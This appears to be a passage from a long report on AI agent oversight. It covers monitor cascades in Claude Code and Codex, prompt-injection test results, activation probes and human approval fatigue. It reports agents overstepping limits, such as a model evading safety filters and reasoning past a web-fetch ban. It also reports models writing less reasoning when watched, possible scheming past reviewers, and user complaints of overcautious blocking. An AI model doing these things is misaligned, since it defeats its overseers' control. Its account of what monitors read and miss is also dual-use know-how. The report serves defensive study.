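The tasks were also built to produce this effect. On standard arithmetic tests, including one that adds irrelevant information to school problems, accuracy stayed high as reasoning grew longer. Inverse scaling is therefore possible, but these results don't measure how often it happens in everyday use.

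The two studies seem to disagree, but the same tendency could explain both results. A model that tries to connect everything it has read will do well when the harm lies in scattered fragments and badly when the extra details are irrelevant. An agent about to change a database faces both situations at once, because its logs may contain one line that matters among a thousand that don't.

Gema and colleagues tested only models from 2025 or earlier. Later work on audio models suggests that training can remove the problem. *Incentivizing Consistent, Effective and Scalable Reasoning Capability in Audio LLMs* (2025) reports that longer reasoning made an untrained model's accuracy collapse, and that ordinary reinforcement learning left it erratic. Rewarding the quality of the reasoning itself made accuracy rise with length to a peak of 76.5%. Adding a penalty for overthinking raised the peak to 77.1%,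 with only 35 to 40 tokens of reasoning.

That is far less text than a coding agent produces, so the result may not apply to coding agents. The problem also persists in newer models, at least under attack. In Anthropic's browsing tests, thinking made Claude Opus 4.8 easier to manipulate.

### Overeager actions

Both studies graded answers, and neither tested whether longer reasoning makes agents take fewer destructive or unauthorised actions. The results may not transfer to such actions, because an overeager step usually helps finish the job. Before releasing Opus 5, Anthropic monitored its use inside the company and occasionally caught it trying to get around safety filters or network restrictions. More rarely, it tried to access a service illegitimately. Anthropic concluded that these attempts were aimed at completing the user's task, not at any goal of the model's own.

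Longer reasoning could make an agent more or less likely to respect a restriction. It gives the agent more time to notice that the restriction applies, but also more time to find a way around it or a reason to think it doesn't apply. In one session, for example, a near-final version of Opus 5 reasoned its way past a ban on fetching web pages, though a single case can't show which effect is more common.

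An experiment could settle this by giving an agent the same tasks at several effort settings and counting both the tasks it finished and the steps it took without permission. Both counts are needed because an agent can finish more tasks by overstepping its permissions. The tasks would also have to be designed to make unauthorised steps more likely, because they are rare in ordinary use. Anthropic found this behaviour in at most one in 10,000 outputs from Opus 5. At that rate, a standard statistical test would need about 470,000 outputs per setting to detect reliably that higher effort had halved it. At the 7.7% violation rate in the ScopeJudge dataset, about 600 calls per setting would be enough, if the calls were independent.

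### ChatGPT's sensitive conversations

OpenAI's routing of sensitive ChatGPT conversations to a reasoning model, mentioned earlier, matched reasoning to stakes in a very widely used product, though in conversation rather than in agents' actions. When OpenAI announced the plan in early September 2025, it justified the routing mainly by how its reasoning models were trained, rather than by the difficulty of the conversations. It had used deliberative alignment, a method that teaches a model to reason about safety guidelines before it answers. In OpenAI's tests, these models followed the guidelines more consistently and resisted manipulation better.

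By the end of the month, OpenAI was testing the system, and its scope had grown. The Decoder noted that the original plan concerned acute distress, whereas Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, now spoke of sensitive and emotional topics in general. In the statement that Willison reproduced, Turley also said that the system might now switch to either a reasoning model or a version of GPT-5 designed for such conversations, so a switch did not always mean more reasoning.

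Many users were furious. TechRadar's *OpenAI responds to furious ChatGPT subscribers* reports that they could not turn the routing off or easily tell when a switch had happened. One user complained of "silent overrides" and argued that adults should choose their own model and tolerance for risk. According to The Decoder, some neurodivergent users, who relied on ChatGPT to organise their thoughts, reported more blocked content, more cautious reactions to neutral statements, and more frequent loss of the conversation's context.

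Complaints like these are likely whenever a router is meant to detect something rare. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania, 0.05% show signs of suicidal thinking, and 0.03% show heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT. If these groups don't overlap, they total 90 messages in every 100,000. A detector that caught all 90 but wrongly flagged 1% of the rest would also reroute about 1,000 ordinary messages, or about 11 for every genuine one. Detecting dangerous actions by agents poses the same problem, since those actions are also rare.

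On 3 October, about a month after announcing the plan, OpenAI said that an updated version of its fast model, GPT-5 Instant, now performed "just as well" as the reasoning model on these conversations. ChatGPT's router would still detect high-stakes conversations, but it would now send them to the fast model, which replies sooner, instead of the reasoning model.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) compares the August and October versions of the fast model. The share of acceptable responses rose from 27.3% to 92.6% on a test about psychosis, mania and delusions, and from 50.7% to 97.6% on one about emotional reliance. OpenAI built these tests around cases that its existing models handled badly, so the low starting scores partly reflect how it chose the cases. Clinicians found 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses from the new model than from the older GPT-4o, although they agreed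 on only 71% to 77% of the ratings.

None of these figures compares the fast model with the reasoning model, and OpenAI gave no numbers to support its statement that the two performed equally well. The case therefore can't show how much the extra reasoning helped while it was in use, only that a company with both options preferred a better-trained fast model once it had one.

OpenAI has since given the fast model some control over its own reasoning. OpenAI describes GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November 2025, as able to decide when to think before responding (quoted in Willison, 2025). If the model doesn't detect that a message is serious, it may therefore not think longer about it.

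### Whether written reasoning measures deliberation

When a developer asks for more reasoning before a risky action, the extra text this usually produces is becoming weaker evidence of more careful thought. In December 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that let people follow what models are doing are weakening. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues add in the accompanying technical report, *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (2026), that some are weakening faster than AISI had expected.

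One of AISI's tests gave models mathematics problems without letting them write down any working. The Chinese news service 凤凰网科技 (Ifeng Tech), in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, compared with about six minutes for earlier models. Even before Astra, the length of task models could complete without written reasoning was doubling roughly every year, according to Ward, Gould, Woodruff and colleagues in *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*.

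Ordinary progress in AI seems to drive much of models' ability to reason without writing and to control their written reasoning. Pachocki and colleagues (2026), in *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, report that models reason better without writing when the base model, the version before any further training, is better at predicting text, and that some architecture changes have the same effect. They also found that reinforcement learning and training on text written by other models can make a model better at controlling what its written reasoning contains.

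AISI tested that kind of control by telling models to leave certain content out of their reasoning. According to Ifeng Tech, recent models did this better than earlier ones but struggled to keep it up over tens of thousands of words. Because the models had explicit instructions, the test doesn't show how often they leave things out unprompted. OpenAI has found that its agents write noticeably less reasoning when they know a monitor is watching. The length of their reasoning therefore depends partly on whether they know they are being watched, so a short explanation doesn't necessarily mean a hasty decision.

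Written reasoning can still be useful evidence when it is incomplete. *Monitoring Monitorability*, a paper published by OpenAI, argues that monitorability is what matters, meaning the degree to which an observer can identify particular aspects of a model's actions, such as whether they will cause harm. For example, an observer can learn something useful if the agent writes that a branch belongs to someone else. But the absence of such a sentence is poor evidence that the agent never considered who owned the branch.

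Astra's result also concerns accuracy, not judgment. Mathematics problems can't show whether a model that solves a hard equation without writing out its reasoning also weighs the consequences of a deletion that way. So the result doesn't make written reasoning pointless for risky actions. In the experiment with harmful fragments, the open models gave many more safe responses when they wrote more.

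Like the text, the effort setting is an unreliable measure of how much a model reasons. In January 2026 OpenAI shortened the standard thinking time of GPT-5.2 in ChatGPT because users preferred faster replies, and by mistake it also shortened the extended setting. Users who had chosen extended thinking for important questions got less of it for more than three weeks, until OpenAI restored the setting on 4 February. OpenAI also warns that thinking times are not directly comparable between models. A rule that requires high effort before every database change can therefore produce a different amount of reasoning after each update, so developers who rely on such a rule have to keep measuring how many bad changes the agent still proposes.

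## Automated monitors arranged from cheap to thorough

A separate monitor can evaluate an agent's proposed action, however much the agent has reasoned. Running a careful monitor on every action takes time and money, so developers often arrange several checks in a cascade, from cheap to thorough. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex, two widely used coding agents, work roughly this way, and both companies have published error rates.

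### Auto mode step by step

In auto mode, which Anthropic described in March 2026, Claude Code puts each action through up to four steps.

1. Software compares the tool with the fixed list of harmless tools described earlier, and with the user's own rules. A match runs at once.
2. File edits inside the project folder also run at once.
3. Shell commands, web fetches, edits outside the project and everything else go to a fast filter. This is a language model that writes a single token, yes to block or no to allow, under an instruction to err on the side of blocking.
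4. If the filter flags the action, the same model examines the same material again and reasons step by step before it decides. The action is blocked only if this check also comes out against it.

At launch, the model was Claude Sonnet 4.6. The filter and the reasoning check receive the same input except for the final instruction, so the reasoning check can reuse nearly all of the filter's processing.

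The filter can be oversensitive because a false flag only leads to a second check, but anything it misses is never checked again.

When an action is blocked, the session continues and the agent receives the reason, along with an instruction to find a safer route and not to work around the block. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code hands control to the user, or stops if no user is present.

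An agent can also delegate part of its task to a subagent, a second agent that the first one instructs. Inside the subagent's session, those instructions look like a user's request, so any action they include would seem authorised. The monitor therefore checks the delegation before the subagent starts, when it can still compare the instructions with what the user asked for. It also reviews the subagent's actions at the end, in case something the subagent read has diverted it.

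### What the monitor reads

The monitor receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's own prose, because an agent that has convinced itself of something false could convince the monitor too. Suppose the shop's agent writes "these branches are all mine" before it deletes them. A monitor that reads this may accept it. Without that sentence, the monitor receives only a request to clean up old branches and a command that deletes them from a shared server.

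Anthropic also removes tool results from the monitor's input, because planted instructions enter through them. A separate scanner reads those results before the agent does and adds a warning if they look like an attempt to divert the agent. An attacker therefore has to get past the scanner and then make the agent propose an action that passes a monitor that never received the attacker's text. But the monitor can't trace where a detail came from. If the agent cancels "job abc123", the monitor can't check whether the agent found that name in a query or made it up.

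Anthropic found that adding the agent's prose and the tool results made the monitor worse at catching overeager actions. Giving it only the tool calls produced the fewest misses, but the monitor then blocked actions that users had plainly asked for.

The ScopeJudge experiments by Caldwell and colleagues support keeping the user's request in the monitor's context. They tested eight models as monitors, each with five amounts of context. The median monitor caught 0.5% of violations when given only general ground rules and the proposed call. When the monitors also had the user's request, they caught between 60% and 94%.

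Adding the agent's earlier tool calls had mixed effects. GLM-5.2 improved from 79% to 87%, but Claude Sonnet 4.6 fell from 81% to 43%, while its false-alarm rate fell from about 9% to 2.5%. A long record of acceptable calls may make the next one look acceptable. This is a little worrying for auto mode, which launched with Sonnet 4.6 and gives it much the same material. But the tasks and instructions were different, so the 43% does not estimate auto mode's performance.

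### What the reasoning check gains and loses

Anthropic measured false alarms on 10,000 real tool calls by its employees. It measured misses on 52 real overeager actions and on 1,000 synthetic attempts to send data outside.

| | Harmless actions blocked | Real overeager actions missed | Synthetic data leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
| Filter, then reasoning check | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

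The cascade blocks an action only when both the filter and the reasoning check come out against it. The reasoning check can therefore remove blocks but never add any, so false alarms can only fall and misses can only rise. In symbols,

false-alarm rate = f₁ × f₂

miss rate = m₁ + (1 − m₁) × m₂.

Here f₁ and m₁ are the filter's error rates. Of the actions that the filter flags, f₂ is the share of harmless ones that the reasoning check still blocks, and m₂ is the share of dangerous ones that it clears. Anthropic's figures imply that f₂ is about 5% and that m₂ is about 11% for overeager actions. Most of the misses that Anthropic examined came from treating a vague request as permission. A model that can reason about why an action might be allowed may be more prone to this mistake than one that can only answer yes or no.

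The sample has only 52 cases, so if 17% means nine misses, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 9% to 30%. The filter's 6.6% isn't a whole number of cases out of 52, so Anthropic may have averaged several runs. Misses can't fall under this design, but the size of the rise depends on only five or six actions. The cases also came from sessions in which an employee refused the action or Anthropic flagged it afterwards, so the sample leaves out overeager actions that nobody noticed.

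### When dangerous actions are rare

The table applies Anthropic's error rates to two hypothetical cases in which the monitor checks 10,000 actions. In the first case, 10 of the actions are dangerous in the overeager way, and in the second, only one is.

| | 10 dangerous actions | 1 dangerous action |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions the filter flags | 849 | 850 |
| Dangerous actions the filter flags | 9.3 | 0.9 |
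| Harmless actions the cascade blocks | 40 | 40 |
| Dangerous actions the cascade blocks | 8.3 | 0.8 |
| Share of blocks that are correct | 17% | 2% |

With 10 dangerous actions, the cascade blocks about 8 of them and 40 harmless ones, so about one block in six is correct. With only one dangerous action, about one block in 50 is correct, even though the monitor is just as accurate. If the filter blocked every action it flagged, about one block in 90 would be correct with 10 dangerous actions, and about one in 900 with only one.

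False alarms also add up over a session. *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (Gao, 2026) calculates that with a false-alarm rate of 5%, ten independent checks of harmless actions give a 40% chance of at least one alarm. With auto mode's rate of 0.4%, 100 such checks give a 33% chance. Anthropic reports that about 10% of sessions at Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, include a block.

When auto mode wrongly blocks an action, the agent usually has to retry once, which is much less disruptive than interrupting the user. But if every action the filter flagged were blocked, an agent doing harmless work would typically reach the limit of 20 blocks after about 235 checked actions, and the user would have to go back to approving actions by hand. With the reasoning check, the agent would typically reach that limit after about 5,000 checked actions.

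In the example with 10 dangerous actions, the reasoning check avoids about 809 false blocks but lets through about one dangerous action that the filter flagged. The check is worth having unless a missed dangerous action does more than about 780 times as much harm as a false block. If a false block costs a dollar in delay, that threshold is $780, and losing a production database would cost far more. So for the highest-stakes actions, there is a good case for blocking whatever the filter flags until the user confirms. Anthropic is already stricter about sending code or secrets outside, which the monitor is not allowed to approve at all.

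### Auto-review

OpenAI relies more on the sandbox. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) describes how Codex runs actions inside its sandbox without review. When the agent needs to cross the boundary, for example to reach the network or write outside its permitted folders, it must request approval. A second agent approves or denies the request in place of the user.

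Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with a snapshot of 10,000 actions from OpenAI's internal use. Of these, 9,280 stayed inside the sandbox. The reviewer approved 713 of the other 720 and denied seven. After four of the denials the agent continued by a safer route, and after the other three it stopped to ask the user. With manual approval, all 720 requests would have interrupted someone.

OpenAI (2026) describes the company's own setup. Common harmless commands may run outside the sandbox without review, the network policy blocks some websites outright, and the reviewer can approve a high-risk action if the user has clearly authorised it. OpenAI also logs what the agent did. When a security alert goes off, another AI agent uses these logs to work out what happened and reports to the security team.

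OpenAI's reviewer receives more material than Anthropic's monitor. According to OpenAI's *Auto-review* documentation, it typically gets the user's messages, the agent's visible updates and relevant tool results, but not the agent's hidden reasoning. It can also look things up without changing anything. This makes it better able to check where a job's name came from, but also more exposed to an agent's mistaken claims and to planted instructions.

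The reviewer is GPT-5.4 at low reasoning effort. OpenAI found that more capable models were better at recognising both risks and users' intentions, but doesn't report whether more reasoning effort would help.

On synthetic tests, the reviewer caught 90.3% of overeager actions and 99.3% of prompt injections that tried to run outside code, expose secrets or upload data. The prompt injection figure fell to 90.2% when OpenAI included destructive deletions and tampering with data, mainly because the reviewer rated some cases as not serious enough to block. OpenAI's researchers often agreed with those ratings. In a third test, the reviewer caught 96.1% of harmful sessions, but a session counted as caught if the reviewer denied any action in it, even if that action wasn't the harmful one.

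The 90.3% isn't comparable with the 83% of overeager actions that auto mode caught, because OpenAI used synthetic cases rather than real ones like Anthropic's. Anthropic's own monitor did much better on synthetic data leaks, catching 94.3%. OpenAI's seven denials in 10,000 actions aren't comparable with auto mode's 0.4% either, since most of those actions never reached the reviewer.

The seven denials also don't show that the reviewer prevented any harm. In a separate sample of requests that users had approved, the reviewer approved 99.1%. At that rate, it would deny six or seven of 720 requests even if users would have approved them all. Users sometimes approve requests carelessly, so some of those denials may still have been right.

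Trębacz and colleagues report that auto-review does not guarantee security and that testers found ways to mislead it. It also isn't meant to protect against scheming, in which a model deliberately hides what it is trying to do, because such a model could make its request look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox. Honest mistakes can also escape review, because an agent can ruin files it has permission to edit without triggering one.

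### A test of both products

Anthropic paid a testing company, Trajectory Labs, to compare how well Claude Code and Codex resist prompt injection. The company wrote 72 scenarios and kept them secret from Anthropic. In each, a successful attack would have caused irreversible harm outside the test, such as financial fraud or the theft of sensitive data. The company ran each scenario 10 times, using the versions of both products that were current on 17 July 2026.

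| Agent | Without a monitor | With a monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5, Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 in Claude Code | 0.09% (average) | 0% for each model |
| GPT-5.6 Sol in Codex | 19.03% | 5.83% |

In 720 attempts against each Claude model, no attack got past auto mode. About 42 of 720 succeeded against Sol with Auto-review.

The test reveals more about the agents than about their monitors. Auto-review stopped more than two-thirds of the attacks that would otherwise have succeeded. Auto mode had almost nothing to stop, because the Claude models resisted nearly every attack by themselves. A fairer comparison would give both monitors the same dangerous actions to judge.

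Anthropic's sponsorship is a reason for caution, though some of the design choices worked against its products. Trajectory Labs developed the attacks against an older Claude model, Opus 4.7, so they might work better on other Claude models than on GPT-5.6 Sol. Sol also ran at maximum reasoning effort, while the Claude models ran at high effort. But both products used a browser connection that Trajectory Labs built, without any safeguards in the companies' own browser tools. This may have affected Sol more, since it was more vulnerable on browser tasks.

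Attacks could also work occasionally even though none of the 720 attempts succeeded. Those attempts were ten runs each of 72 scenarios, and runs of the same scenario tend to turn out alike, so the effective sample size is closer to 72. Even if attacks worked in 4% of all such scenarios, a sample of 72 would include no successful attacks about 5% of the time.

OpenAI released a new version of Auto-review shortly before Anthropic published these results in August, and Anthropic acknowledges that the new version could change the results. Anthropic has also strengthened auto mode, partly in response to red-teaming. In October it announced that auto mode would become the default in most Claude apps on its Pro, Max and Team plans, but the published error rates for auto mode come only from Claude Code.

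### Money and delay

Caldwell and colleagues' prices suggest that money is rarely the obstacle to monitoring. The 195,880 judgments in their experiment cost about $812, or less than half a cent each. Giving a monitor more context often wasn't worth the extra price. Showing GLM-5.2 the full transcript instead of just the request and the tool calls nearly doubled its price, from $3.22 to $6.01 per 1,000 calls, but it caught 86% of violations instead of 87%, and its false-alarm rate fell by less than one percentage point. Some of the remaining error may be in the labels, since the five professional testers who judged each call were unanimous on only 88.1% of them.

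Delay can matter more. In *StepGuard*, Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small four-billion-parameter monitor to check every tool call before it runs. Much of the training data consisted of paired sessions, identical up to a risky step, after which the agent acts safely in one and unsafely in the other. Other examples showed the same tools used harmlessly, so that the monitor would not learn to treat a tool's name as a sign of danger.

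StepGuard took 0.6 seconds per call. On the prompt-injection benchmark AgentDojo, this came to 2.53 seconds per task, or 7.24% of the total time. Attackers' success rate fell from 25.1% to 1.2%, and the agent completed about as many legitimate tasks as before. On AgentDyn, attackers' success rate fell from 21.2% to 9.3%, but the share of legitimate tasks completed also fell, from 73.3% to 66.7%.

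So a small monitor can check every action in a short task, where a cascade would save about two and a half seconds at most. Over 1,000 actions, the delay grows to 10 minutes. If a filter sent only 8.6% of those actions to StepGuard, the share auto mode's filter passes on in the example above, StepGuard would add less than a minute, plus the filter's own running time.

Fixed rules are an even cheaper first stage. In *StepShield* (2026), rules that cost nothing to run decided 74.2% of an agent's steps, and a language model judged the rest at $0.0003 each. This cut the cost of checking 1,000 steps from 30 cents to about 8. The saving hardly changed when the share of rogue behaviour rose from 1% to 20%, because the rules still sent only about a quarter of the steps to the model. That makes the cost predictable, but suggests that the rules send steps to the model mainly because they are unclear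 rather than dangerous. Any harmful step that the rules classify as safe with high confidence never reaches the model.

More reasoning doesn't always make a monitor better either. Islam, Alam and Surdeanu (2026), in *A Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning Framework for LLM Guardrails*, note that existing safety monitors that reason about a user's prompt are slower than those that answer directly and don't consistently outperform them. Their own monitor, which generates arguments for both a safe and an unsafe reading of the prompt before deciding, outperformed both kinds in their tests.

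### Reading the model's activations

A first stage can need almost no extra computation if it reuses work that the agent's model has already done. As a model processes text, it computes large sets of numbers called activations. A probe is a small classifier, often a weighted sum, that developers train to detect a property of the text from those numbers. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a probe on a model with 27 billion parameters needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, while a separate classifier with four billion parameters needs about eight billion. Using a probe requires access to the model's activations, so its users are usually the model's developer or people running an open model.

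*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) is the study closest to routing by stakes. The researchers trained probes to recognise conversations where a model's output could have serious consequences, such as those about medical or investment advice. The training examples were synthetic, and the test examples came from six other datasets, one of which involved tools.

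The probes ranked conversations about as well as medium-sized language models did, using roughly a millionth of the compute. But when McKenzie and colleagues allowed false alarms on only 1% of low-stakes conversations, the best probe caught 43% of high-stakes ones and the best language model caught 55%. Neither is good enough to be used alone. A probe used as a first stage can be set to allow far more false alarms, so that it catches more of the high-stakes conversations.

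McKenzie and colleagues therefore built a cascade that sends cases with middling probe scores to a language model and averages the two scores. This usually worked better than either method alone for the same amount of computation, although it didn't beat their strongest language model. Its weakness is that the language model never checks cases with extreme probe scores. One probe rated a question about carrying a food delivery through emergency exit doors as high-stakes because of the word "emergency". A harmful request scored lower when it followed a request for a holiday itinerary. For rare dangerous actions, auto mode's approach of sending everything suspicious for further checking is safer than sending only uncertain cases.

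Cunningham and colleagues developed a similar cascade at Anthropic to stop people from getting help with weapons such as biological and chemical ones. A probe checks every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a separate classifier. The final score gives the probe a weight of 55% and the classifier 45%, so an exchange that the probe scores high can still be flagged when the classifier scores it low. In auto mode, by contrast, the reasoning check overrules the filter. During a month-long trial on real traffic, the probe passed on about 5.5% of exchanges, and the system flagged 0.05% of queries for refusal. The system used about a fortieth as much computation as running a single classifier on every exchange.

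*Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes probes that detect requests for help with cyberattacks. A cascade that sent only the probe's uncertain cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash made fewer errors than Flash alone, at about a fiftieth of the cost, though the error bars were wide. Simple probes did badly on long text, which matters for agents because their sessions can be very long. One trained on short prompts missed 99% of attacks inside long ones, because it averaged over the whole text and diluted the few harmful passages. Newer designs that look for the most suspicious stretch of text missed as few as 3%.

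All three studies mainly classified conversations or prompts, and the evidence on agents' actions is less encouraging. On AgentDojo, Gao tested a probe that read the agent's activations just after it received a planted instruction and predicted whether the agent would carry out the attack. The probe had an AUROC of 0.92, meaning that a randomly chosen unsafe attempt would score higher than a randomly chosen safe one 92% of the time. But at a threshold set to limit false alarms to 5%, it caught none of the 38 cases in which the agent carried out the attack. Another of Gao's probes had a false alarm rate of almost 19% at a threshold meant to allow 10%.

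The test was small, and Gao counted a case as flagged if any of ten attempts raised an alarm, which makes false alarms more likely than in a single run. Even so, a high AUROC is poor evidence that a probe will work at the threshold a developer needs. Gao calculates that a developer needs at least 59 independent harmless examples just to set a threshold that keeps false alarms to 5% with 95% confidence.

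Two other papers apply probes directly to tool calls. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) finds that simple probes can detect mistaken tool calls, including types of mistake they weren't trained on. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) proposes estimating the risk of each call from the activations just before the agent makes it, then using that estimate to decide whether to allow the call, review it, run it in a sandbox or block it. If the estimates were reliable at usable thresholds, this would match oversight to risk with almost no extra computation per action.

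### Errors that agent and monitor share

An agent and its monitor often come from the same company. Auto mode launched with a Claude model checking Claude agents, and Auto-review uses a GPT model to check GPT agents. If both models take "clean up the old branches" to include a shared server, the agent will propose the deletion and the monitor will allow it.

Suppose, for example, that one in 1,000 of the actions an agent proposes is dangerous, and that its monitor misses 10% of dangerous actions when the two systems' errors are unrelated. Dangerous actions that get through then make up one in 10,000 of all proposed actions. If half of the dangerous actions instead come from a misreading that the monitor always shares, the monitor misses all of those and 10% of the rest. It therefore misses 55% of dangerous actions overall, and the share that gets through rises to 5.5 in 10,000 proposed actions.

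Tests capture this only if the dangerous actions come from the kind of agent the monitor will supervise. Anthropic's 52 overeager actions came from real Claude sessions, so the 17% miss rate should include the effect of shared errors. Synthetic cases may miss this effect, because whoever generates them usually makes them recognisably dangerous. That may be one reason Anthropic's monitor did better on synthetic cases than on real ones, although the types of action also differed.

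None of these studies directly measured whether agents and monitors make the same errors. ScopeJudge used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini both as monitors and as agents under test. Caldwell and colleagues warn that a model might favour its own calls, but they did not control for this. Because their agents ran on models from five companies, the same data could be used to test whether monitors miss more violations by agents built on models from their own family.

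Trębacz and colleagues give a reason to expect that even a monitor built on the same model will catch some of the agent's errors. They argue that an agent under pressure to finish its task tends to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer only has to decide whether the action should run. Giving the monitor less of the agent's prose also helps, because it can't pick up mistakes from text it doesn't read. But neither a separate reviewer nor less of the agent's prose helps if both models would misread the user's words.

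A monitor that uses different evidence may help more. Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe's scores agreed less closely with a separate classifier's than two classifiers' scores did with each other, and that combining the probe with a classifier worked better than combining two classifiers. McKenzie and colleagues likewise found that adding a language model improved the results even though it was weaker than the probe. Both findings concern pairs of monitors, though. A probe reads the agent's own activations, so if those activations don't represent a server as shared, the probe may have nothing to detect.

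Ordinary software can avoid the problem for facts it can check. *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate* (2026) describes a monitor for agents' final answers that runs code first. The code rejects an answer if none of its main figures appears in any tool result, and it recalculates sums and averages from the retrieved data. A language model reviews only the remaining cases, to check whether the agent answered a different question from the one the user asked. For actions, Claude Code's lookup of whether a repository is public serves the same purpose, because the result doesn't depend on either model.

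## Human approval and its limits

Nobody can look up what the shop's owner meant by "old branches", so somebody has to ask. Getting the owner to read the question carefully after a day of similar ones is much harder than putting it on a screen.

People can oversee an agent by approving each action, approving a plan, answering its questions, or reviewing the work afterwards. If the shop's owner approves each action, the agent shows the exact command before running it. The command to delete the shared branches would appear on the screen, but the owner might approve it without reading it closely if it's the fortieth prompt of the afternoon. If the owner approves a plan instead, they read only one description, in plain words. But a plan to "remove stale branches" may not mention the shared server, because the agent hasn't looked at the branches yet.

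The owner can see exactly what is in doubt from a question such as "Should I also delete the copies on the server?", but someone or something has to notice the doubt first. In one case inside Anthropic, an agent failed to upload a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site instead. Auto mode blocked the attempt and asked the user what to do next.

Reviewing an agent's work after it finishes avoids interruptions. At Adobe, agents build and check web pages in auto mode, and engineers receive finished pull requests to review. Nuro runs research agents overnight and has pull requests ready for review by morning. This works because a pull request normally changes nothing in the main project until somebody accepts it. If an agent has already sent an email or deleted a backup, a reviewer can only discover the damage, not prevent it.

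### What a person can add

The owner knows things that are not in any file and that a monitor cannot reliably infer, such as which colleague still uses a branch or that the shop's biggest sale starts tonight.

The owner also has authority that a monitor lacks. A monitor might correctly predict that the owner would agree to refund 200 customers, but it can't consent on the owner's behalf. If a branch belongs to a colleague, the owner may not have authority over it either, and the agent should ask the colleague.

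A person can also be accountable, because they can explain a decision to customers or a court and bear the consequences. That gives them a reason to be careful, but only if they actually make the decision. A developer who approves hundreds of commands without reading them takes on the blame but prevents little harm.

People can judge an agent's actions well when they concentrate. In the ScopeJudge experiments, Caldwell and colleagues used the F1 score, which combines the share of violations a judge flags with the share of its flags that are correct. A perfect judge scores 1. Agreement among the professional testers who labelled the actions corresponded to a score of 0.78, while the best monitor scored 0.66. The comparison favours the testers somewhat, because their labels also served as the correct answers for the monitors. The testers also had no other task, whereas a developer usually sees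 an approval prompt in the middle of other work.

### One dangerous command among many

In August 2026, Anthropic published a study of how well people review permission prompts. It hired 1,053 professional testers through a research vendor to work in a test environment. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not what the study measured. Partway through each session, one prompt showed a clearly dangerous command in place of the real one, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Only the text of the prompt changed, so nothing dangerous could run.

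Of the 1,053 commands, the testers stopped 143 (13.6%) and auto mode stopped 937 (89%). Anthropic also reports how many commands only one of the two stopped, and the other figures in this table are calculated by subtraction.

| | Tester stopped it | Tester approved it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Auto mode stopped it | 137 | 800 | 937 |
| Auto mode allowed it | 6 | 110 | 116 |
| Total | 143 | 910 | 1,053 |

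If either a human or auto mode could have blocked a command, together they would have stopped 943 commands (89.6%), only 0.6 percentage points more than auto mode alone.

If the testers' mistakes had been unrelated to auto mode's, their overall performance suggests they would have caught about 16 of the 116 commands that it allowed, but they caught six. They stopped 15% of the commands that auto mode caught and only 5% of those it missed, a difference that is unlikely to be due to chance. Some of the missed commands probably looked less dangerous to both people and the model, so it seems that a human and a monitor may share errors, as an agent and its monitor may.

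The testers also got worse over time. They stopped about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while auto mode's rate stayed flat. This supports Turan's assumption, in his simulation, that reviewers tire. But even the most tired reviewer in that simulation catches 20%, whereas these testers began at about 17%. Fatigue explains only a small part of the failure, because testers who never tired would still have approved about five in six of the dangerous commands.

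Fatigue may not explain the entire decline either. Anthropic doesn't say whether it randomized when the dangerous prompt appeared. If the timing wasn't random, the testers who had already answered 50 prompts may have included more people who work quickly and read little.

### How far the study can be trusted

Anthropic sells the monitor that won the comparison, and published the study to explain why it was making that monitor the default. The study describes the planted commands only as clearly dangerous, so outsiders can't judge how obvious they were or whether they suited auto mode's rules. Having the vendor record the answers gives some protection against bias, but not against a choice of commands that favoured the monitor.

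The testers also had little at stake. They weren't working on their own code, and they might reasonably have assumed that nothing in a test environment matters much. A developer whose own customer database is at risk would probably read more carefully. But people who know they are being evaluated tend to take more care than usual, which could bias the results in the opposite direction.

A more basic limitation is that a planted command tests attention but not knowledge of the user's intentions. The command had nothing to do with what the tester wanted, so a tester who noticed it needed no private information to reject it. Such information would give the shop's owner an advantage over any monitor when deciding about the old branches, but the study gave testers no chance to use theirs. The planted commands were also easier for auto mode to catch than some real cases. Auto mode missed 11% of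 them, compared with 17% of the real overeager actions in Anthropic's earlier test.

The study also doesn't report false alarms. A reviewer who rejected everything would have scored 100%. Indiscriminate rejection is unlikely to explain auto mode's result, because its false-alarm rate in the earlier test was 0.4%, but there is no comparable figure for the testers.

Even so, these objections are unlikely to explain the whole gap. If developers working on their own code caught three times as many dangerous commands as the testers, they would catch about 41%, still less than half of auto mode's rate. The evidence is therefore fairly strong that a monitor is better than routine human approval at spotting obviously dangerous commands, but it is much weaker for ambiguous ones.

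### Fatigue and trust

The result fits older computer security research, cited by Caldwell and colleagues, which found that users click through most of the warnings they see and that familiarity makes them less concerned. *Safety Sentry* (Chen, Hu and Wang, 2026) links frequent approval prompts to two problems that researchers have studied for decades in people who work with machines: alarm fatigue, in which people stop responding to alarms because there are so many, and automation bias, the tendency to rely too heavily on an automated system's output. It cites a 1997 paper by Parasuraman and Riley and a 2012 systematic review of automation bias by Goddard, Roudsari and Wyatt, among other work.

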